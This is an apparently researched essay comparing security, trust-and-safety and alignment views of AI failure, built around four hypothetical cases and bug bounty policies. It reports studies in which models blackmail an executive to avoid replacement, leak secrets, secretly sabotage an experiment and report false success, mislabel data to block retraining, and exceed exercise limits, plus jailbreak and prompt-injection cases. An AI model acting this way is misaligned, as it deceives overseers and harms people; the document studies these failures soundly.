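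This reply is stronger on the rules than on the counting. A security researcher outside the company can demonstrate a leak with a few harmless files, but estimating prevalence requires a random sample of private conversations, which only the company holds. Independent auditors with access to such samples could check the numbers. Until they do, outsiders have to take a low reported rate largely on trust.

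A company's figures also cover only its own service. Basu (2026), in *Anthropic report*, recounts that Claude blocked the most sensitive requests from researchers who wanted to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily or evade immune defences. The platform they were using sent those requests to a rival model with weaker safeguards. In February, OpenAI described a similar case in which its model refused to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. Each refusal would look like a success in the company's statistics, even though the harm may still have happened.

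### The four cases against a written policy

*Leaked files* breaks Anthropic's policy, which covers anyone who submits inputs, prohibits unauthorised access to private information and lists prompt injection as abuse of the platform. But the policy doesn't help much, because the stranger who planted the text may have no account to ban and the employee did nothing wrong. A trust and safety team could measure how often such leaks happen, but would need security engineers to stop them.

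In *Dangerous answer*, the user violated the policy twice, by seeking help with an attack and by jailbreaking the model to get it. The team would probably ban the user and look for others who had used the same wording. It would not treat one successful jailbreak as proof that the safeguard had failed, because it expects some requests to get through. That attitude is sensible for insults or petty fraud, but much less so for help with a biological weapon, where a single success could outweigh millions of correct refusals and a low prevalence would not be reassuring.

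The *Distressed user* is the case this profession is best prepared for, and the clearest failure of the four by its standards. Still, a usage policy doesn't fit the case well. Anthropic prohibits using its products to promote self-harm, but this person broke no rule, and the harm came from the chatbot's replies. The company needs a second standard for how the model should behave, and has to sample whole conversations to apply it. Reviewers who checked each reply separately might find nothing wrong and miss the encouragement that built up over hours.

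In *Cheating agent*, a trust and safety team would probably see a defective product and pass the complaint to the engineers, because nobody asked for anything prohibited and no user or bystander was harmed. The team could still apply its method by defining "the agent broke a stated rule" as a class of violation, labelling a sample of the agent's work and estimating the rate. But reviewers would have to recognise the cheating to label it, so the estimate would be too low if the agent hid what it had done.

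## The alignment view: a failure is a model acting against its developers' intentions

Alignment researchers would count the cheating itself as a failure, even though nobody attacked the agent and nobody was hurt. The field's original definition of failure was narrower because it required harm.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) studied accidents, which they defined as "unintended and harmful behavior that may emerge from poor design". In an accident, a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, but the system does something harmful and unexpected. They thought talk of superintelligent machines had made the public debate needlessly speculative, so they illustrated most of their problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

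"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box will probably knock over a vase in its path, and nobody can list every object it should leave alone. The designer may have the right objective but find it impractical to check often, so the robot has to guess from a few checks. Or the robot may learn badly, for instance because its training didn't resemble the place where it works.

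Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, observed that most people divided AI risks into accidents and misuse, where a person uses AI unethically. They objected that this division covers only the last step before the harm, and added a structural perspective to include the incentives and competition that led to it. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

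The word "accident" doesn't quite fit that crash. In *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant pointed out that negligence falls between accident and misuse, because nobody intends the harm. The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that people do blame companies for accidents with their products, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX.

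### How a model departs from its developers' intentions

Reward hacking can happen without a bug in the code. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) gives the example of a robotic vacuum that earns a reward for collecting dirt. It might learn to puncture its bag and collect the same dirt forever. At first, the vacuum earns its reward by cleaning the floor, as its owner wants. Once it punctures the bag, its reward keeps rising while the floor stays dirty. A more thorough search for ways to increase the reward is more likely to find this trick.

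In goal misgeneralization, the score correctly rewards what the developer wants, but the system learns a different goal from it. For example, a developer might train a program to collect a coin in a video game where the coin always lies at the far right of the screen. "Get the coin" and "run to the right" then earn the same reward. If the developer later moves the coin, the program may run skilfully past it to the right-hand edge. Testing on the original levels would not reveal the problem.

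A model that behaves deceptively also hides that it has acted against its developers' intentions. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro worked as a research agent in a simulated AI laboratory. The project lead had overruled the agent's objection to an experiment. In one run, the agent replaced the experiment's input file with one full of zeros, so the job ran normally but changed nothing. It reported that the job had completed successfully and admitted the swap only when the project lead asked direct questions. If it had refused openly, the team would at least have known that it still disagreed.

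Developers' intentions can be hard to establish. In another simulation, a founder closing his company asked OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to delete the record of a $35,000 payment to himself, and it complied. Lynch and colleagues call this harmful compliance. In another run, GPT-5.5 warned the investors from the founder's laptop after he had told it to stop, which they count as misalignment despite the good motive. OpenAI's published specification for its models rules out both actions and calls for a refusal. Google had published no comparable document for Gemini, so Lynch and colleagues judged the sabotage using Anthropic's document for Claude as a reference point. Like trust and safety teams, alignment researchers need a written standard, because without one they have to infer what the developer wanted.

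### Why a tendency can count before any harm

Alignment researchers now often treat a model's tendency to act badly in a given situation as a failure in itself, even if that situation hasn't come up yet. Security researchers, by contrast, expect a demonstrated break, and trust and safety teams mostly count what has happened in real use.

Suppose a company's AI agents carry out N tasks. A fraction q of the tasks give the model both a reason and an opportunity to do harm, and in those cases it does harm with probability p. The expected number of harmful acts is Nqp. With 100 million tasks, q at one in 100 million and p at 0.9, the company should expect about one harmful act. If it gives its agents more authority and q rises to one in 100,000, it should expect 900, although the model hasn't changed. A prevalence estimate measures the product qp, so it would have looked excellent before the agents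 got more authority. Measuring p on its own requires a test that deliberately gives the model a reason and an opportunity to do harm.

Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*. He wrote that if a system would hurt people as soon as it became powerful enough, its designers have already built the wrong system and shouldn't rely on its weakness. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) described a situation close to this in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for the evaluation group METR. They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

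### Blackmail in a simulated company

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (June 2025) is the best-known attempt to measure such a tendency. It tested 16 models from several developers. Each model played "Alex", an agent that could read all of a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. In the main scenario, Alex had instructions to promote American interests. It then read that the company was changing direction and that an executive, Kyle, would replace it that afternoon with a model that had different goals. Other emails revealed that Kyle was having an affair, so Alex could blackmail him, though nobody had told it to.

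The researchers varied the conditions to find out what caused the behaviour. In one version they removed the conflict over goals and kept only the threat of replacement. In a separate scenario they did the reverse: they guaranteed that the model would stay in service, and a supposed competitor that shared its goals asked for confidential blueprints. They ran each model 100 times in each version. The rates for seven of the models were:

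| Model | Blackmail: goal conflict and threat | Blackmail: threat only | Leaking blueprints: goal conflict only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95% | 78% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 1% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When the scenario contained neither a threat nor a conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and only one run of Llama 4 Maverick leaked information. So the pressure in the scenario caused the behaviour. Direct instructions reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%.

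### Were the scenarios too contrived?

An obvious objection is that the researchers designed the scenario to produce misbehavior. They repeatedly revised the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and they closed off the honest alternatives by suggesting that colleagues had already failed to persuade Kyle and that the rest of the board was out of reach. Anthropic acknowledged that real workplaces offer more choices. It also acknowledged that a model that reads about an affair may infer that it should use the information, a possible "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage must eventually go off.

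Later work at the company gave the objection some support. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that Claude had treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as its training data suggested an AI in such a story would. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

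Anthropic replied to the objection in 2025 with a further experiment, in which researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test or in real use. The model stated that the situation was real in 21.4% of 500 runs. It blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those runs, compared with 6.5% of the runs in which it stated that it was in a test. More realistic scenarios might therefore produce more blackmail. But the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, so something else could have caused both the conclusion and the blackmail. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect how it arrives at an action.

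The study is good evidence that models from many developers could act this way under pressure, but it doesn't show how often a company should expect it. The behaviour is harmful even if the agent is only continuing a story, because it still sends the blackmail email.

### What newer models did in 2026

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (May 2026) reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the original test, after changes to their training. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) repeated the blackmail and espionage scenarios on models from several companies, and all of them clearly refused the espionage. The paper concluded that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios.

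Lynch and colleagues wrote such scenarios and found other failures. They ran the simulated laboratory 20 times with each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 runs and hid this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 hid an unauthorised action once, and the other ten models never did. Most of those ten sometimes blocked or altered the experiment without permission, but told the team. The researchers had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the rates are not a fair way to rank the models. Gemini also remarked in 12 runs that it might be in a test.

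They also ran a test that involved no affair or imminent shutdown. They asked models to grade transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction, where the correct label was "non-compliant". When Claude Mythos Preview was told that transcripts with this label would be used to train such refusals away, it gave the wrong label 85.6% of the time. When it was told instead that the wrong label would discourage refusals, the rate fell to 16.7%. The transcripts were the same, so what the model was told about the label's use affected its answer.

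Some of the behaviour has also affected real people. Lynch and colleagues describe an agent that published a personal attack on a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib after he rejected its code. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a hacking exercise that Britain's AI Security Institute gave Claude Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. In one incident, it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic disagree about why newer models behaved better, which could be because of improved training or because the models were aware of being tested.

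The real-world consequences of a model's actions don't establish what it was trying to do. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four other cases in which Claude broke into real systems after evaluators had told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A security researcher would record four intrusions, but an alignment researcher also has to ask whether Claude had noticed that the targets were real.

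### Does alignment need a security mindset?

Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that his point about optimization applies to AI as well as to ordinary software. He imagined a program that accepts one kilobyte of input, which allows about 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs, and supposed that 10¹⁰⁰ of them make it misbehave. A random input then has a 10⁻²³⁰⁰ chance of making the program misbehave, so random testing would almost certainly never find the fault. An attacker who understood the program might find it, and so might a search with no attacker involved, like the one that leads a robotic vacuum to puncture its bag.

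Yudkowsky's remedy is to rely on fewer assumptions. A careful programmer stores only scrambled versions of passwords that can't be turned back into the originals, rather than hiding a password file in a safer place, so a thief who reads the file still can't log in. Similarly, Yudkowsky wanted an AI system to wait for a person's approval before it used a new ability, rather than count on somebody noticing and pressing a stop button. In a second essay, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, he wrote that nobody can add this kind of robustness to a finished system. Companies usually fix the bugs that appear in everyday testing and then ship products with holes that only "adverse optimization" would reveal.

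The machine learning researcher Quintin Pope and others reply that a model in training is not an adversary looking for weaknesses. Attackers adapt, so a defence that stops 99% of new attacks today may soon stop almost none. The training process doesn't adapt in this way, so a method that produces a model with good values 99% of the time won't become less reliable because it has been used. Users do attack chatbots, but a chatbot doesn't normally steer an ordinary conversation towards its own jailbreak. Pope accepts that a badly misaligned model would be an adversary, but he thinks developers should avoid creating one, and that teaching a model good values isn't a contest with an enemy. He also considers machine learning unusually tolerant of changes, since developers can often double a model's size without breaking anything, while a small change can ruin a cipher.

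Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that a later book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares offers little evidence for its prediction of catastrophe. All three have a stake in this dispute, because critics say their company's work will destroy the world. But the complaint also applies to the 2017 essays, which rely on invented conversations and analogies.

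Pope's argument is strongest on how models acquire their general character. Kutasov and colleagues greatly reduced misbehaviour in scenarios like the blackmail test by training a model on conversations in which it advised people on ethical dilemmas. Those conversations were nothing like the test, and no adversary undid the improvement. Pope's 99% figure is less reassuring if the remaining 1% is a model that a company copies into millions of workplaces.

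Yudkowsky's argument is strongest when a system is searching for a high score or a way around an obstacle. An agent with a lasting goal and a rule in its way has a reason to look for gaps in the rule. In the simulated laboratory, Gemini inspected the software and found a place where nothing checked the input file. Developers can also create this pressure themselves. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training a model on scenarios like the blackmail test can improve its score without making it behave much better elsewhere, making the problem harder for developers to detect. Developers therefore have good reason to use a security mindset when they test and supervise agents, even if Pope is right that it is a poor guide to instilling values.

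### The four cases and the model's intentions

In *Leaked files*, the assistant did something that neither its developer nor the employee wanted, but it may have mistaken a stranger's instruction for a legitimate one. Alignment researchers would want to know whether it would have sent the documents even without that mistake. In Anthropic's espionage scenario, models also sent secrets to an unverified stranger, but they did so much more readily when the leak served a goal they already had. Better filtering of incoming email might prevent the mistake without changing a model's tendency to leak secrets when doing so serves its goals.

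Zwetsloot and Dafoe would class *Dangerous answer* as misuse, and Lynch and colleagues would call it harmful compliance. The model acted against its developer's intentions, but the harmful plan came from the user. An alignment researcher would be more interested if the model had recognised the danger and helped anyway.

In *Distressed user*, the diagnosis depends largely on how the developer trained the chatbot. If the training rewarded replies that people liked, and people liked agreement, the chatbot may have encouraged the user because encouragement scored well, much as a cleaning robot might collect the same dirt twice to earn more reward. Amodei and colleagues would call that an accident caused by a wrong objective. Zwetsloot and Dafoe would also ask whether competition for users had discouraged the company from correcting it.

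*Cheating agent* is the clearest failure of the four on this view, even if the program works and the customer is happy, because the agent broke the rules to raise its score. Alignment researchers would rerun the task with different rules and scores to see whether the agent cheats again, and would check whether it reported what it had done. They would worry much more if it had hidden the cheating, because its developers could no longer rely on its reports when they gave it more important work.

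## Whether a failure needs an attacker

Security researchers call a weakness a failure only if someone could exploit it, while alignment researchers don't require an attacker. Trust and safety teams fall between the two, because they treat a user as a possible attacker, victim or both. For example, a teenager who talks a chatbot into giving her extreme dieting advice is both, because she has got round a rule that exists to protect her.

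The disagreement affects how organisations collect reports of AI failures, because they have to decide what to ask on the form and which reports to accept.

### What a report should ask

The OECD has developed a common framework for reporting AI incidents. *When it comes to AI incidents, safety and security are not the same*, an article on the OECD's AI website by people who had also worked on *Position: Mind the Gap*, warns that security specialists may not adopt the framework because it collects too little information about attacks. It argues that every security incident is a harm event, but that many harm events are not security incidents. In one accident it lists, a British traffic camera misread the text on a pedestrian's shirt as a number plate, and officials fined an unrelated person. In one security incident, fraudsters in China allegedly used AI face-swapping to get past facial recognition.

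Investigators need different information depending on whether someone caused the failure deliberately. If a facial recognition system keeps failing to recognise people with certain features as human, an investigator needs to know whom this harms and how. If people deliberately change their features so that a home security camera using the same technology doesn't detect them, the investigator also needs to know how hard the disguise is to create, how many people know about it, how common the camera is and whether other products share its components. The OECD framework didn't cover those additional questions. Without the answers, a security team can't judge whether a public warning would help defenders more than attackers.

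People who study accidents have the opposite complaint. If a robot injures a worker and the form requires a detailed description of the attack, the person filling it in has nothing to write, and the facts about the injury may get lost. The article compares such cases to a lettuce leaf that kills someone even though nobody attacked the food supply.

The article proposes either explicitly leaving security incidents out of the framework or adding questions that apply only to them. The second option seems better, because the person who reports an incident often doesn't know the cause. For example, the article lists a case in which Google's image search returned anti-Semitic pictures for "Jewish baby strollers", allegedly because of a hate campaign. Someone who saw the pictures couldn't have told whether the search engine had picked up a prejudice by accident or a group had manipulated it. A form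 for accidents only would require that person to know the cause before the investigation. The article acknowledges this difficulty and calls for a clear way to pass a report from the safety process to the security process.

The claim that every security incident is a harm event also depends on what counts as harm. In *Leaked files*, the thief might never read the documents, and the employee might never suffer consequences. Security researchers would still count the loss of control over the files as harm, but a trust and safety team that measures harm to people might not. Many security reports describe no incident, because researchers usually hope to report a vulnerability before anyone uses it. An incident form has no natural place for those reports, even if it includes many questions about attackers.

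### The flattering chatbot of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the chatbot had become too flattering and would support even delusions and destructive ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines as the single-minded pursuit of human approval.

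OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the cause in some detail. In the last stage of training, the model writes replies to a prompt, several "reward signals" score them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. The signals cover such things as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with changes to the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

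A calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a reply's reward is (1 − w)r₁ + wr₂, where r₁ is its score on the main signal, r₂ is its score with users, and w is the weight on the users' score. If a candid reply scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9, their rewards are 0.9 − 0.5w and 0.6 + 0.3w. Training therefore favours flattery once w exceeds 0.375. Developers can produce a flattering model without wanting one if they give too much weight to users' scores, which are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

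The update passed OpenAI's checks before release. Its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It watched early use and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

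OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". The longer account admitted that the release had been "the wrong call" and that sycophancy could raise safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour. OpenAI called it neither a vulnerability nor an incident. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the longer account read like a good post-mortem of a service outage, except that the fault was a "personality bug".

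The security definition doesn't cover the case, because no one had broken in or exploited a weakness. Trust and safety staff would see possible harm to users, though none of those users had violated a policy. The case fits the alignment definition best, because OpenAI's published specification for its models discourages sycophancy and the training had rewarded something other than what the company wanted.

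If a hostile group had caused the same change by using thousands of fake accounts to press thumbs-up on flattering replies, the resulting model and the harm to users could have been identical, but the security team would have been dealing with data poisoning. OpenAI would have had the same reason to restore the old version. It would have needed a different plan afterwards, because a hostile group can open new accounts and try again, whereas a badly chosen weight stays corrected once someone fixes it. Knowing whether there was an attacker therefore helps much more with preventing a repeat than with deciding whether the product has failed.

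The assumption that failures come from attackers had also influenced OpenAI's testing. The safety tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user", although the company also checked answers about topics such as suicide and health. It used its tests for hallucination (confident but false statements) and deception more to track progress than to block a release. After the rollback, it promised to block launches over problems with a model's behaviour, even without perfect measurements. A broader definition of failure might not have been enough to stop the April release, though, because OpenAI had heard its testers' doubts and gave more weight to the users who liked the model.

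### What 264 companies agree to hear about

Companies publish rules on which flaws outsiders may report and which reports earn a reward. These rules show what each company treats as a security problem. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the rules of 264 companies that make AI products. They took the companies from nine of the research firm Gartner's product lists and searched bug bounty platforms, company websites and the standard files where websites list a security contact. Of the 264 companies, 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting a vulnerability, and another 40% paid rewards. Only 48 (18%) mentioned AI problems in their rules, but the share was 48% among those that supply models.

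The researchers divided the passages about AI into 422 units and classified them. Two of them classified the same 100 units separately as a check and agreed closely (Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, was 0.82). They then counted how often the rules put each kind of flaw in or out of scope. The most relevant results were:

| Flaw | Times named | Times in scope | Share in scope |
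|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 9 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model through its answers) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The paper's introduction gives 17% for hallucination, but one in seven is 14%. All these percentages leave out the companies that never mention the flaw, so the figure for jailbreaks is based on 11 companies, not 264. A company whose rules don't mention AI may still accept a report. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had fixed a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its rules didn't mention AI vulnerabilities.

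Even on these small numbers, an attacker doesn't seem to be enough to make a flaw reportable. Every jailbreak involves someone trying to get past a safeguard, yet eight of the 11 companies that mentioned jailbreaks excluded them. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and it also doubted that it could ever fully prevent jailbreaks. Other companies turned away AI reports because the model was behaving as expected, nobody could show a security impact, or they couldn't reproduce the result. Amazon described some excluded problems as questions of "responsible AI usage". By contrast, companies were very willing to hear about model extraction. Piao and colleagues suggest that this is because model extraction threatens the companies' own intellectual property.

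Companies accept an AI flaw more readily when the rules describe it by what an attacker gains, such as another customer's data, than when the rules describe bad text. Some people read this as support for the fairly traditional view that a failure needs an attacker. They compare the model to a spelling checker, because nobody expects its maker to stop it from correcting an abusive letter. The comparison is weaker for a model that writes the letter itself, and weaker still for one that brings up self-harm unprompted.

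Piao and colleagues also compared the rules with 320 incidents involving companies in their sample, taken from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation 15%. Another 25% were failures and limitations of the systems themselves, and 11% concerned privacy. In their summary of the findings, they describe "most" incidents as content safety problems, but the first two categories add up to 41%. Only 5% of the companies accepted vulnerability reports about content safety problems.

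The comparison is suggestive, but it has several weaknesses. The database depends on press coverage and public submissions, so it overrepresents newsworthy events, and a company may fix a security flaw without anyone hearing of it. Its incidents end in December 2024, so it misses the GPT-4o update and any later incidents involving AI agents. A narrow bounty also doesn't prove neglect, because a company may handle harmful content through moderation and its own tests. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies at least monitor such content through dedicated reporting channels and share enough data for outsiders to study the harm, but they don't argue that bounties should cover it.

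### The largest developers' rules

Google was paying for reports outside the strict definition of a vulnerability well before ChatGPT existed. In *Expanding our Vulnerability Reward Program to combat platform abuse*, Brown and Henson (2018) formally invited researchers to report ways of getting past the company's defences against abuse, fraud and spam. Both worked in trust and safety, and they were applying security teams' method to some of the problems in their own field. A report still had to involve an attacker, but the attacker no longer had to break into a system.

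In October 2025 Google moved AI problems into a separate reward programme. *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) asked people to report harmful content through each product's feedback button, because the button records the model version and user context that Google's safety teams need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, Google considered a reward programme unsuitable for content issues and excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and "alignment issues". But the programme pays up to $20,000 for attacks that leak sensitive information or change a victim's account. A researcher who used planted text to make Gemini send out a stranger's email could therefore earn thousands of dollars, but would earn nothing if similar text only made it say something rude.

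OpenAI has gone furthest towards accepting failures without an attacker. On 25 March, OpenAI (2026) announced a public "safety" bounty for problems that pose a real risk of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". It complements a security bounty that had rewarded 409 vulnerabilities since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Staff from both programmes sort the reports and can move them between the two, much as the article on the OECD's website recommended for incidents. One category in the safety bounty covers planted text that takes over a victim's agent. Another covers an OpenAI agent that performs "some potentially harmful action" not listed elsewhere. For this category, the researcher must show that the harm is plausible and material, but nobody needs to have attacked the agent.

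The safety bounty still excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI sometimes runs private programmes on particular dangers, such as biological weapons. It considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and a discrete step would fix them. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the top reward as $7,500, for severe problems that a researcher can reproduce consistently and knows how to mitigate. The GPT-4o update would have been hard to report on those terms. A user could have shown that the chatbot was flattering him, but only OpenAI knew which reward signals it had changed.

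OpenAI's bug bounty programme accepts reports of planted text that hijacks an agent only if the attack works at least half the time. This threshold saves staff from investigating flukes, but it also excludes unreliable attacks that a criminal could repeat until one succeeded. Ten leaks in 100 attempts are quite good evidence of a flaw. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, also objects to the threshold and notes that the programme had rewarded only six reports so far. Its author thought the most likely explanation was that the systems were already fairly robust.

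Anthropic separates the subjects more sharply. Its public security bounty, under rules from May 2026, covers only its infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations are out of scope, and Anthropic asks people to send those to a different email address. Under the rules, Anthropic also holds users responsible for some of an agent's mistakes. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, has a mode in which it changes files without asking each time. If another program then runs one of the changed files, Anthropic considers the person who switched the mode on responsible.

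Yet Anthropic has paid for some of the jailbreaks that its public programme excludes. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, from May 2025, offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, a single technique that works on many prohibited requests, against classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic later opened a separate channel for jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of its Claude Fable 5 model. In these programmes Anthropic judges a jailbreak by how much harm the answer could do, as a trust and safety team would, whereas in its ordinary bounty it considers whether someone has broken into its systems.

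Microsoft's *Finding a common language to describe AI security threats* (2019) presented a vocabulary that the company had developed with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center to describe both intentional and unintentional failures. Microsoft's guide for people who sort reports of AI security problems covers only the intentional ones, although the research behind it deals with both. The company's own testers have a wider job, though. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), an account of their work, they look for both security impacts, such as stolen data, and safety impacts, such as hate speech or self-harm content.

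Microsoft applies the narrower definition to outsiders' reports of problems in its Copilot assistant. It normally pays nothing for a prompt injection with no security impact on "users other than the attacker". It rates severity by security impact and assesses content problems separately. Meta was among the nine companies that Piao and colleagues judged most supportive of AI reports, but it still excluded problems that no one could reproduce consistently.

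### Whom the rules protect

The table applies these public rules to the four cases. "Probably" marks an inference where the rules don't address the case directly.

| Case | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Leaked files* | Yes, if the attack works at least half the time | Yes, as a leak of sensitive data | Probably, if the cause is a flaw in the product's code | Probably, since the victim is not the attacker |
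| *Dangerous answer* | No, except in private programmes | No, use the feedback button | No, except in special programmes | Probably not, since only the attacker sees the answer |
| *Distressed user* | Case by case, if there is a discrete fix | No, use the feedback button | No, use a separate email address | Probably not, as a content problem |
| *Cheating agent* | Only with plausible and material harm | Probably not, as an alignment issue | Probably not, unless the agent gets past a permission check | Probably not, without a security impact |

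Only *Leaked files* has a good chance of being accepted everywhere. *Dangerous answer* also has an attacker, but every public programme rejects it or probably would. In *Leaked files*, the attacker hurts another customer, and companies mostly pay when a researcher can show an effect on another user or on the company itself. This is a sensible way to limit rewards, since anyone can produce endless rude or mistaken replies in a private conversation. But it suits *Dangerous answer* badly, because the user's intended victim may never have used the product. Google argues that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, which is true of the conversation, but what the user does afterwards may affect other people.

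In *Distressed user*, the only person harmed is the one typing. A feedback button may well give Google's engineers better information than a bounty report would, but only if the user reports the problem. A person whom a chatbot has encouraged for hours may be grateful and press thumbs-up instead. Ratings like that probably helped make ChatGPT more flattering in April 2025. Google would have to find such cases by sampling conversations, or hear about them from relatives.

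*Cheating agent* falls outside nearly all the rules because the customer is satisfied and nothing has been stolen. OpenAI's safety bounty would accept a report if the cheating had caused material harm. An alignment researcher would want the company to know earlier, while the agent is cheating on small tasks.

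## Whether getting past a safeguard is a failure in itself: the Claude Fable 5 dispute

Most AI companies exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties, but in June 2026 the US government treated a jailbreak as grounds for forcing two models off the market. The case resembles *Dangerous answer*, except that the two sides disagreed about whether the answer was dangerous.

### From release to suspension and back

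Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, which Anthropic rates as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to trusted partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for the general public and has classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests.

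Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a way past those classifiers. Fable refused to review code for security problems but did related work when they worded the request as a repair. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call on another subject, and then told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, heard instead that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback.

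Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes the next day to withdraw both models. That evening the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposed export controls. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including those inside the United States and those on its own staff. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

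On 26 June the Commerce Department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the technique, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### The government's case

The reason Lutnick gave in his letter was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter included no technical details.

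David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, made a fuller case on social media the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said a trusted partner had got past the guardrails that separated the consumer model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He also said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks thought a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon had to be serious. In Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had received no details in the first call and had never refused to fix anything.

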